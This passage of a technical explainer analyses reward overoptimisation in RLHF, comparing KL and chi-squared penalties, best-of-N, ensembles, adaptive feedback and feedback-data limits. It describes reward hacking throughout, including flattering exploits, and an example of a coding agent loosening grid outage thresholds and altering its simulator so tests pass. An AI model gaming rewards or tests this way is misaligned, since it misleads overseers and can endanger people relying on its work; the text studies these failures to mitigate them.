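π₀(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − c)/β),

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the chatbot the recommended β is 0.07. Exploits then make up 4.8% of answers, and the regret is 0.04, well within the guarantee of 0.29.

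### Is best-of-N optimal?

Best-of-N can give an answer at most N times as often as the base policy does, because each of its N draws has the base policy's chance of being that answer. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and the proxy overrates it by at most √(Nε²). A small N, on the other hand, may miss the good answers altogether. For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues bound the regret, up to constants, by

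C★ log(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²).

Ignoring the logarithm, the best N is about (C★/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order (C★ε²)^(1/3). With C★ = 10 and ε = 0.001, N is about 460 and the regret is of order 0.02, compared with 0.003 for the χ² penalty. Huang and colleagues also prove that no choice of N avoids the slower rate in general. If ε² is inversely proportional to the number of labels, halving the regret bound takes eight times as many labels with best-of-N and four times as many with the penalty.

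The difference nearly disappears when the best policy doesn't raise the probability of any answer by too large a factor over the base policy. Suppose answers are either right or wrong and the base policy is right 10% of the time. A policy that keeps only the base policy's correct answers makes each of them ten times as likely, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N then comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimum.

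Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, needs no training either. It draws N answers to estimate c, then goes through N draws, accepts each with probability (r̂(y) − c)/(1 − c), or zero if that is negative, and returns the first answer it accepts. For the chatbot with β = 0.07, it accepts every exploit, 40% of good answers and no poor ones. Extra draws only bring it closer to the χ² policy, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, but it needs more draws, about 3,200 in the numerical example above.

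They tested both methods on maths and science questions with 8,192 draws per prompt. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, with the small model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error, as the theory predicts for tasks with right and wrong answers. The setup also gave the pessimistic method an advantage, because they tuned β but kept N fixed.

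Best-of-N looks better still when the question is how much proxy reward a policy can gain for a given KL divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the maximum. The ideal KL-penalised policy satisfies log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = r̂(y)/λ plus a constant. Averaging this under π and under π₀ and subtracting gives

gain in proxy reward = λ [KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π)].

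In tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-N came close to this limit at every divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO (direct preference optimisation, a direct alignment algorithm) fell well short. At high divergence, best-of-N needed almost 10,000 draws per prompt to come this close. But the limit applies to the reward that the method optimises, so when that reward is a flawed proxy, gains from exploiting its flaws count as much as any other gains.

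### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Suppose the base policy gives a certain exploit once in a million answers and the proxy overrates it by 1. The mean squared error is only 0.000001. A policy that always gives this exploit has a KL divergence of 14, so with λ = 0.05 the KL penalty is 0.7, less than the 1 it gains from the error. The policy's coverage coefficient is a million, so the χ² penalty is about 500 even with β as small as 0.001. The possible overrating grows with the square root of the coverage coefficient. The χ² penalty can offset this overrating because it grows with the coefficient itself, while KL divergence here grows only with the coefficient's logarithm.

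The three-answer chatbot shows the same contrast. The weights of the two penalties are not on a common scale, so the relevant comparison is how each column changes as the penalty weakens.

| Penalty weight | Exploits with KL | True reward with KL | Exploits with χ² | True reward with χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.70 | 3% | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.69 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 53% | 0.38 | 6% | 0.75 |
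| 0.02 | nearly 100% | 0.00 | 12% | 0.71 |

A χ² penalty can still fail if it is too weak. At a weight of 0.002, this chatbot also gives only exploits. But a developer has much more room for error in choosing the weight.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to DPO. DPO treats λ log z as an answer's implied reward, where z = π(y)/π₀(y), and fits these implied rewards to the comparisons. The paper's method, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z. The z term comes from a χ² penalty. The logarithm stays because a χ² penalty alone can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, and then the answer's reward can't be recovered from the policy. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal policy under χPO can make an answer about 11 times as common as before, up to a constant, compared with about 22,000 times under a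 KL penalty.

With n comparisons, rewards between 0 and R, and a finite class Π of policies that includes the ideal one, χPO's regret is at most of order

V e^(2R) √(C★ log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where V limits the differences between implied rewards. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the policy in Π that the data covers worst. Some overoptimisation is therefore the algorithm's fault, since the same comparisons contain enough information to compete with any well-covered policy. The factor e^(2R) is 7 for R = 1 but 22,000 for R = 5, because comparisons that one answer almost always wins reveal little about the size of its lead. The best β also depends on C★, which the developer doesn't know. And if people's preferences don't come from a single reward at all, the paper proves that no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data covers the best policy.

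### Caution based on correlation

A designer who writes a proxy by hand may have no estimate of its squared error. Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the proxy has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward under the base policy. Put both rewards on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy, and let g and G be the averages that a new policy earns on the proxy and on the true reward. The proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By Cauchy–Schwarz, no policy can raise the average of that remainder by more than √(C(π) − 1), so

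G ≥ [g − √((1 − ρ²)(C(π) − 1))]/ρ.

If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is better than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues don't guarantee that any policy makes it positive, and they show that such a guarantee is hard to give in general.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* finds the exact worst case over every true reward with the assumed correlation:

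G ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) √(C(π) − 1 − g²).

Here the true reward is instead split into ρ times the proxy plus a remainder. Part of the policy's shift from the base policy shows up as proxy reward g, so only the rest can lower the true reward without affecting the proxy. For the chatbot, where ρ is 0.95, the two bounds give the following changes in true reward.

| Policy | Actual change | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Exact worst case |
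|---|---|---|---|
| Always good | +0.31 | +0.21 | +0.26 |
| Always exploit | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.49 |

The robust method also gives its penalty more weight when the proxy is poor. On the standardised scale, Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty has a weight of √(1 − ρ²), which never exceeds 1. The robust method's weight is √(1 − ρ²)/ρ, which is 0.33 when ρ = 0.95 but 9.9 when ρ = 0.1. In five environments, the robust method achieved higher worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and its results varied less when the correlation changed. Both methods need a value for ρ, which a developer can measure only with some true rewards.

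In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the occupancy measure instead of to the choice of action in each situation. In their insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step can still drive the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They estimate the divergence by training a second network to tell the new policy's situations from the base policy's. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

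| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

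Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that occurred when the proxy was optimised without one. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, penalising actions did little more than that. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a single-turn chatbot, because no later situations follow its response. In that task, χ² beat KL by less than the spread between KL runs.

### Ensembles of reward models

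Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. A simpler option is to average the models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the policy trained on the average of k models approaches the policy trained on their expected reward at a rate of 1/√k. If the models' errors are independent and average zero, this limit is the policy that the true reward would produce. If the models share a bias, the limit has the same bias, because averaging removes noise but not bias.

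Shared errors are likely because developers often fine-tune all the models in an ensemble from the same base model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared ensembles of separately pretrained models with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and found several real reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve GSM8K problems using other models' judgements as its reward. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one, but accuracy still rose and then fell during training, while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

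Methods that use disagreement as a warning have the same weakness. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces a reward when value estimates or annotators disagree about it, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in small benchmarks. The method assumes that larger errors come with more disagreement, so it would miss flattery that every annotator enjoys.

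### Fresh feedback on the policy's own answers

A developer can also ask people about uncertain answers instead of avoiding them. Zhu and colleagues suggest having people compare the pairs of answers whose difference in features the data covers worst. In the four-answer example, ten more comparisons of answers 2 and 3 would cut the chance of ranking them wrongly from 27% to 5%, while ten thousand more comparisons of answers 1 and 2 would leave it at 27%.

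For a language model, the simplest approach is to collect ratings of the current policy's answers during training. After training with a KL penalty of weight 0.2, the three-answer chatbot gives exploits 5% of the time instead of 1%, so 1,000 ratings include about 50 exploits instead of 10. If raters recognise them, the next reward model corrects the error before further training makes exploits more common. Fresh ratings add data on the answers that training has made more common, which no penalty can do.

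If raters fall for the exploit, the new ratings confirm the error. Suppose each round of training uses the latest policy as its new base policy, again with a penalty of 0.2. Exploits then rise from 5% after the first round to 13%, 29% and 53% after the next three, although each round stays close to the one before. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, study this feedback loop under the assumption that each recorded preference probability may be wrong by up to κ. With h as the difference between two answers' values of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), changing the probability by κ changes the expected log loss by at most κβ|h|, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The worst-case objective is therefore the ordinary loss plus

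κβ × the average of |h| over pairs of the policy's own answers.

This extra penalty keeps the policy closer to the base policy. It slows useful changes as well as the drift towards exploits, because it contains no information about which way the raters are biased.

### What caution costs

Cautious training loses reward when the proxy is right. Suppose the chatbot's rarest answer really is worth 1. A policy that maximizes the proxy earns 1, while the χ² policy with β = 0.07 earns 0.81. If that answer is instead a worthless exploit, the first policy earns 0 and the χ² policy earns 0.76. By choosing the χ² policy, the developer gives up 0.19 if the proxy is right and gains 0.76 if it is wrong.

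With a perfect proxy, the penalised policy's regret is at most βC★/2. This bound is 0.07 if the best policy always gives good answers, but 3.5 if it always gives the rare one, which is too large to guarantee anything. Caution gives up little reward when the base policy already does the right thing fairly often, and a lot when progress requires something new. It gave up little in Huang and colleagues' experiments. With their largest reward model, the pessimistic method raised Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K by 12.4% and best-of-N raised it by 13.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

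Laidlaw and colleagues' results are harder to interpret this way. The χ² penalty on occupancy achieved 84% of the improvement available from the true reward in traffic control and 86% in insulin dosing, but only 11% in pandemic policy. The pandemic proxy omits the political cost of some decisions, so some of the shortfall may come from the proxy rather than caution.

A developer who can score some answers with the true reward can estimate the loss before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the true reward of the ideal KL-penalised policy is an average of the true rewards of the base policy's answers, each weighted by exp(r̂(y)/λ). By scoring one sample of answers with both rewards, the developer can compare many penalty weights, or several reward models, without training a policy. About 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough in their tests, but weaker penalties needed more.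 With a weak penalty, the estimate depends mostly on the few answers with the highest proxy rewards, and a small sample may contain none of the exploits that the trained policy would produce.

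## How much feedback does strong optimisation need?

Developers can't correct an exploit until they have seen an example of it. If the base policy gives an exploit with probability q, a sample of n answers contains none with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Reducing that probability below 5% takes about 3/q answers. For the three-answer chatbot, where q is 0.01, the exact number is 299. If the exploit appeared once in a million answers, developers would need about three million answers, far more than most could pay people to read.

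A larger sample also raises the optimisation pressure that a policy needs to reach an unseen exploit. A policy that always gives an answer with probability q under the base policy has a KL divergence of log(1/q) from it. An exploit more common than 1% would probably have appeared among 299 answers, so a policy that always gives an unseen exploit needs a divergence above about 4.6. With three million answers, the threshold rises to 13.8, so ten thousand times as much data only triples the divergence needed. The protection is also partial, because a policy that gives a one-in-a-million exploit a tenth of the time has a divergence of 1.1.

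Optimisation can also speed up the search for exploits. Suppose the proxy scores the one-in-a-million exploit above every other answer. Best-of-10,000 then returns it about 1% of the time, so people have a 95% chance of seeing it if they read 300 of the chosen answers. This still requires generating and scoring three million answers, but that costs much less than paying people to read them all.

### A joint limit from comparisons and KL divergence

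Aouad and colleagues derive a similar logarithm for the amount of true reward that training can gain. Their model has a large stock of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the answers relevant. Before any prompt arrives, the developer chooses M pairs of answers and learns which is better in each pair. The policy then uses these labels to pick a relevant answer. Its average KL divergence from the base policy can be at most K, and the base policy ignores rewards, so it earns μ on average. The gain over μ is at most

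σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality. For any function f of the chosen answer's reward, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under the base policy. Let f be t(r − μ) for some positive number t. The base policy chooses without regard to reward, so its answer's reward is an ordinary normal draw, and the average of e^(t(r − μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2). Therefore

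t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which minimises the right-hand side, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). Gao and colleagues saw this square-root growth in the early part of their curves.

The limit from M follows from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which at most 2pM on average are relevant to a given prompt. An answer that nobody compared has an expected reward of μ, so choosing it gains nothing. Let Z be the amount by which the best of the compared, relevant answers exceeds μ, or zero if none does. The gain can't exceed the average of Z. Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(r − μ)) over those answers, the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives the same inequality as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

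The table shows how slowly the data ceiling rises, in units of σ. The last column gives what one method achieves with error-free labels and a large enough K.

| Comparisons M | Ceiling, p = 1 | Ceiling, p = 0.01 | Achieved, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77 | 2.26 | 2.1 |
| 300,000 | 5.16 | 4.17 | 3.2 |
| 300 million | 6.36 | 5.59 | 4.1 |

With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37%. Doubling the ceiling would take about a trillion comparisons. Data helps more when p is small, because the ceiling rises faster when there are few relevant comparisons. With p = 0.01, the same increase in data raises the ceiling by 84%.

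In the last column's method, raters compare every pair in a set of √(2M) answers, which ranks the set completely. When a prompt arrives, the policy draws up to e^K of the ranked, relevant answers at random and gives the best one. M = 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 answers, and the best of 774 normal draws is on average 3.2σ above the mean. Because log √M is half of log M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M and K are large.

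Noisy labels don't change the ceiling. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the method ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, and Aouad and colleagues prove that the loss from ranking errors vanishes as M grows. But their bound on this loss is very loose. If the noise scale in the labels equals σ, the bound doesn't drop below σ until M is around 10⁷⁰, so developers can't use the theorem to work out how many noisy labels are enough.

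### How fast should the KL budget grow?

Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller K doesn't make full use of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the ranking method stops gaining at K = 6.7, which best-of-N reaches with about 2,100 draws. The ceiling stops rising at K = 13.3, which takes about 1.6 million draws. The theory therefore fixes K only to within a factor of two, which leaves a very wide range for N. It is more useful for deciding how much to increase N as the data grows. After collecting ten times as much data, a developer could multiply N by somewhere between 3 and 10.

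Overoptimisation doesn't occur in the model because its proxy scores each answer at the expected true reward given the labels. An answer that nobody compared therefore scores μ. Proxy reward and true reward then agree on average for every policy, and a budget larger than the data can support does no harm. But a neural network trained on the same labels can give a very high score to an answer unlike any in its data, and a larger K lets the policy find that answer. The rule for K thus gives the point where increasing K stops helping, and the harm beyond that point depends on how the reward model errs on unfamiliar answers.

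### Testing the law on trained reward models

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of conversations with chatbots and sampled 600 answers to each. Their 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers per prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts to increase the size. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For every dataset size, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any level of pressure, and fitted these maxima with a constant plus a multiple of √log M. The table compares this formula with three alternatives by R², the share of variation that each explains.

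| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | exponential reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the noisy runs, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, yet the peak reward still followed the curve closely. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for √log M over log M. For the smallest proxy, the difference was never statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better when the labels were exact.

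The two formulas are hard to separate because they have almost the same shape over this range. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in log M differs from √log M by at most about 4% of the total rise. They also give similar forecasts. Another thousandfold increase in data would add 85% of the improvement seen so far under √log M, and 111% under log M. Under either formula, a developer buying more labels would need several times as much data for each further gain as for the previous gain of the same size.

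The fit is better evidence for the shape of the law than for the reasons behind it. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so nobody had compared the answers that the proxies scored. In the theoretical model, such answers all have an expected reward of μ, so the gain would be zero. The proxies still produced a gain because they had learned features that carry over to new answers. The theoretical model represents this generalisation only through p.

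The experiment also can't test the ceiling itself, because the fit leaves both the constant and the slope free. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of at most 8.0. With p = 1, the ceiling would stop rising with data at about 1,500 comparisons, because K would be the tighter limit from then on. Gold reward kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, which could happen if p is about 0.005 or less, or if the proxies stayed well below the ceiling throughout. Gold rewards also weren't normally distributed on the four prompts that the researchers examined. They had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

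### How much must a designer specify to avoid catastrophe?

A developer may care more about avoiding a disaster than about the size of the gain. Marklund and colleagues study this for an agent that knows its environment and fully optimises a fixed proxy. They measure how much the designer has conveyed as the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the average number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. A comparison has two possible results, so its label adds at most one bit, and a proxy built only from M comparisons contains at most M bits about the true reward. Other sources, such as the human writing a language model learns from, can add more.

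Their theorem uses four more quantities. The last column gives values for a small example.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary value | Highest average true reward of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward | 0.95 |
| Primordial value | Highest average true reward from fully optimising a reward function that contains no information about either | 0.01 |
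| Safety threshold | The level below which performance counts as catastrophic, set between the other two values | 0.9 |
| Attainability | The chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome brings it about | 0.001 |

In the example, each outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. A random 1% of outcomes are safe, and the agent can bring about a random 0.1% of them. The agent knows which ones, but the designer has to fix the proxy without knowing. Write d(v, u) for the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u:

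d(v, u) = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)).

We can see how much information the proxy needs by dividing the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups and picking one group at random to be attainable. Each outcome is then attainable with probability 0.001, as required. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in whichever group is attainable. If the proxy contains no information about safety, that outcome is safe with probability 0.01. Raising this probability to v takes at least d(v, 0.01) bits. Safety in one group is independent of safety in the others, so information about one group doesn't help with the rest, and the proxy needs at least 1,000 × d(v, 0.01) bits in total.

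The agent's average true reward is the average of v over the groups. Since d is a convex function of v, the total number of bits is lowest when v is the same in every group. Staying at or above the threshold therefore takes at least

1,000 × d(0.9, 0.01) ≈ 5,500 bits.

The general theorem likewise divides d by the highest attainability of any outcome. To allow negative rewards, it also adds half the standard deviation of the true reward to the primordial value, which lowers the requirement in this example to about 3,200 bits.

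The designer would need many more labels than bits. When 99% of outcomes are unsafe, the label on a random outcome is nearly always "unsafe" and provides only 0.081 bits on average, so reaching 5,500 bits takes at least 68,000 labels. A designer who labelled random outcomes and rewarded only the safe ones would need about 230,000 labels. That would find about 2,300 safe outcomes, enough for a 90% chance that the agent can attain at least one of them.

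Marklund and colleagues describe a realistic case in which a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could patch this loophole after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible loopholes to exclude in advance. They suggest that specifying a single acceptable future might take terabytes of data, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them because any one is unlikely to be attainable. These figures are guesses, and they assume that the designer can't describe many acceptable futures with one short rule.

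Marklund and colleagues prove that a limited agent can still produce gains. Their proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent noise, so the proxy can contain arbitrarily little information about the true reward if η is small enough. The agent starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and optimises the proxy under a KL penalty. As pressure rises from zero, true reward grows at a rate of η times its variance among those policies, by the same covariance identity that applies to the chatbot. If 95% of the policies earn 1 and the rest earn 0, then η = 0.1 gives a rate of about 0.005 per unit of pressure. The theorem guarantees that some amount of pressure beats the contemporary value, but the improvement may be this small.

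### What counts as catastrophic performance?

The same researchers have since changed their definition of catastrophe. The primordial value depends on what a fully competent agent with an unrelated goal would do to the world, which is hard to know for any real environment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore replace both reference values. Baseline value is the expected total reward if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the expected total reward of a sequence of states that is independent of what the designer wants and follows the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

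V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

People have spent a long time making the world suit them, and η measures how much of that benefit the agent undoes. (This η is unrelated to the one in the noisy proxy.) A robot that knocks over a vase performs below baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the distance from there to orthogonal value.

The worked example is a 48-by-48 grid with two hidden squares, one that the designer wants to be near and one to avoid. Past human effort has brought the state close to the good square, and continued effort tends to bring it closer. The baseline value is 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. A path that ignores both squares averages zero, so an agent that scored 3.9, half the baseline, would be 0.5-catastrophic.

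A grid can't show whether losing the whole 7.8 would feel like a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues turn to the building game Minecraft. The shortest programs there produce a world of random blocks or one of only air, and either would wipe out a city that a player had spent years building. The program for random blocks is 12 characters long, and they argue that no program of that length could describe a city the designer wants or one the designer detests. The argument is informal and assumes an ordinary programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest program.

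Regret doesn't capture these distinctions. The chatbot that gives only exploits has the maximum regret of 0.8, but whether that is a catastrophe depends on how well its users would have managed without it. Worst-case value is a poor reference point too, because it describes an agent that deliberately seeks what people hate. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) does define total catastrophe as the worst possible value, and proves that any misspecification, however small, allows a proxy that leads there. The proof constructs a proxy that differs from the true objective only in a tiny region around the true objective's lowest point, but it doesn't show how often training would produce such a proxy.

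One weakness of the new definition is that it averages over the designer's uncertainty. Suppose an agent in the grid example has a 99% chance of earning 9 and a 1% chance of earning 0. Its expected total is 8.9, above the baseline, so by this definition its performance isn't catastrophic to any degree, even though one deployment in a hundred earns nothing. A designer worried about rare disasters would need to look at the whole distribution of totals.

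The change does not affect the calculation of 5,500 bits. In that example, any outcome chosen without regard to the true reward is safe with probability 0.01, so the lower reference value is the same under both definitions.

### What if one label is informative about many outcomes?

The results on data ceilings and on catastrophe both assume that the rewards of different answers or outcomes are independent, so a label on one provides no information about the others. Real preferences have far more structure. For example, someone who dislikes one insulting answer will probably dislike a reworded version of it.

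Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption in their earlier paper. They divide outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The same bound holds, but it depends on the attainability of a whole group instead of a single outcome. They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case, where either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is, the bound does not change.

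The conclusion depends heavily on that extreme case. Suppose each group in the safety example contains 1,000 outcomes, and each is attainable with probability 0.001 independently of the others. At least one outcome in a given group is then attainable 63% of the time, and the required information falls from 5,500 bits to about 9. A real agent presumably needs an amount between these figures, but nobody has measured it. The groups are also fixed and known in advance, whereas a reward model has to learn which outcomes are alike and may group them wrongly.

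Learning can be much faster when rewards depend on a fixed set of features. If the true reward is a weighted sum of d features, every comparison that involves a feature helps to estimate its weight for all answers, which is how cautious training could choose an answer that no rater had seen. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes earlier results for objectives that include the KL penalty. Given data that covers the best policy, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best value of the penalised objective grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary reward without the penalty. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 10 times as much data with the penalty and 100 times as much without it.

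These rates are compatible with √log M because the two measure different things. With a fixed penalty, the target policy does not change as data accumulates, and regret measures the remaining distance to it. Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy could usefully move if the developer relaxed the limit on KL divergence with every new batch of data. Reaching a fixed, modest target can take little data even when each further extension of the target takes a lot.

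### Choosing comparisons during training

Both theories also assume that the designer supplies all the feedback beforehand. In the safety example, the agent could instead propose attainable outcomes one at a time, asking the designer whether each is safe, until it finds one that is. If 1% of outcomes are safe, this takes 100 questions on average, whereas planning for every environment takes 230,000 verdicts. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest learning preferences online, with the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of. The designer must then be able to recognise an unsafe plan before the agent carries it out.

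Adaptive comparisons, which Aouad and colleagues leave for future work, would also help in their model. With 300,000 exact comparisons, a knockout tournament can find the best of 300,001 answers, because each comparison eliminates one. The winner averages 4.6σ above the mean. If the developer picks the pairs in advance, the same number of comparisons can rank 774 answers, and the best of those averages 3.2σ above the mean.

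*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive feedback on a 9-billion-parameter language model. The algorithm updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. An ensemble of small networks estimates how uncertain the reward model is, and the algorithm uses this estimate to select which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 choices between the original policy's answers.

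Some of this tenfold saving comes from more stable training rather than from choosing better questions. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive number to every training signal. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, both simulated the raters and evaluated the results, so the experiment measures how efficiently the policy learned to score well under that model, including any flaws it has. Asghari and colleagues expect a million choices under their method to match a billion under ordinary RLHF, but this extrapolates to 5,000 times the largest dataset in their comparison.

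Adaptive comparisons can also reduce the data needed to handle large reward differences, which made χPO's regret bound grow exponentially. An answer whose reward is 5 higher than a weak rival's wins 99.3% of their comparisons, and one whose reward is 6 higher wins 99.8%. Telling these two answers apart takes roughly a thousand comparisons with the rival, but about 20 with each other. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) proves that, for an algorithm with active exploration, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the range of rewards.

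A simpler option is to repeat the process in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts from a gold model with 7 billion parameters. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds so far gave the best results. Restarting from the base policy each round was the most robust choice, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

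For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds. Every design that Wolf and colleagues tried still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth round, even though the labels came from the same gold model they used to measure success.

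## When does more feedback stop helping?

Wolf and colleagues' labels all contained some information about the true objective, but human labels may not. When feedback is weak, each label contains only a little information, and collecting more makes up for it. But no amount of feedback can distinguish between two true rewards that would produce the same feedback.

Suppose the developer of the three-answer chatbot doesn't know whether the rare answer is an exploit worth 0 or excellent advice worth 1. If raters prefer it to a good answer 55% of the time when it is excellent and 45% of the time when it is an exploit, the majority verdict of about 270 comparisons is right 95% of the time. If the rates are 51% and 49%, the same accuracy takes about 6,800 comparisons. But if raters prefer the rare answer 70% of the time in either case, because flattery pleases them as much as excellent advice does,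 even a million comparisons would only confirm the 70% and wouldn't show which kind of answer it is.

The resulting loss is permanent. To prove this, consider two possible worlds in which the answer to any given question has the same distribution, and let g be a number such that any policy's regrets in the two worlds add up to at least g. The developer's first question can't depend on which world is real, so the question and its answer have the same distribution in both. The same is then true of the next question and its answer, and so on through all n questions. The trained policy therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, whatever the training algorithm. Its expected regrets in the two worlds add up to at least g, so in one of them its expected regret is at least g/2, however large n is.

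For the chatbot, g is 0.2, so by this argument, regret is at least 0.1 in one world. The exact floor is 0.16, the same as for cautious training given these two possibilities. Only a different kind of evidence can lower it, such as a check on whether users were better off a month later.

### Is the feedback biased or only weak?

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is unreliable on a share a of prompts, the hard ones. Two possible true rewards differ only on those prompts. There, raters choose a given answer with probability ½ + e in one world and ½ − e in the other. If γ is the loss from choosing the policy that suits the wrong world, then after n queries on random prompts the expected loss is at least

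(γ/4) exp(−n a κ), where κ = 2e log((1 + 2e)/(1 − 2e)).

For small e, κ is about 8e². The proof bounds the KL divergence between the two possible datasets. Labels on ordinary prompts add nothing to it because they have the same distribution in both worlds, and each label on a hard prompt adds κ, so the total is at most naκ. A standard inequality then implies that any method of guessing the world errs with average probability at least ¼ exp(−KL).

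The theorem's bound falls exponentially as n grows, so the number of queries it requires is only of order 1/(ae²). With a = 0.05 and e = 0.1, reducing the loss to 1% of γ takes at least about 800 queries. The theorem therefore doesn't imply the claim, in the abstract of the third version (15 September 2025), that any algorithm needs exponentially many samples.

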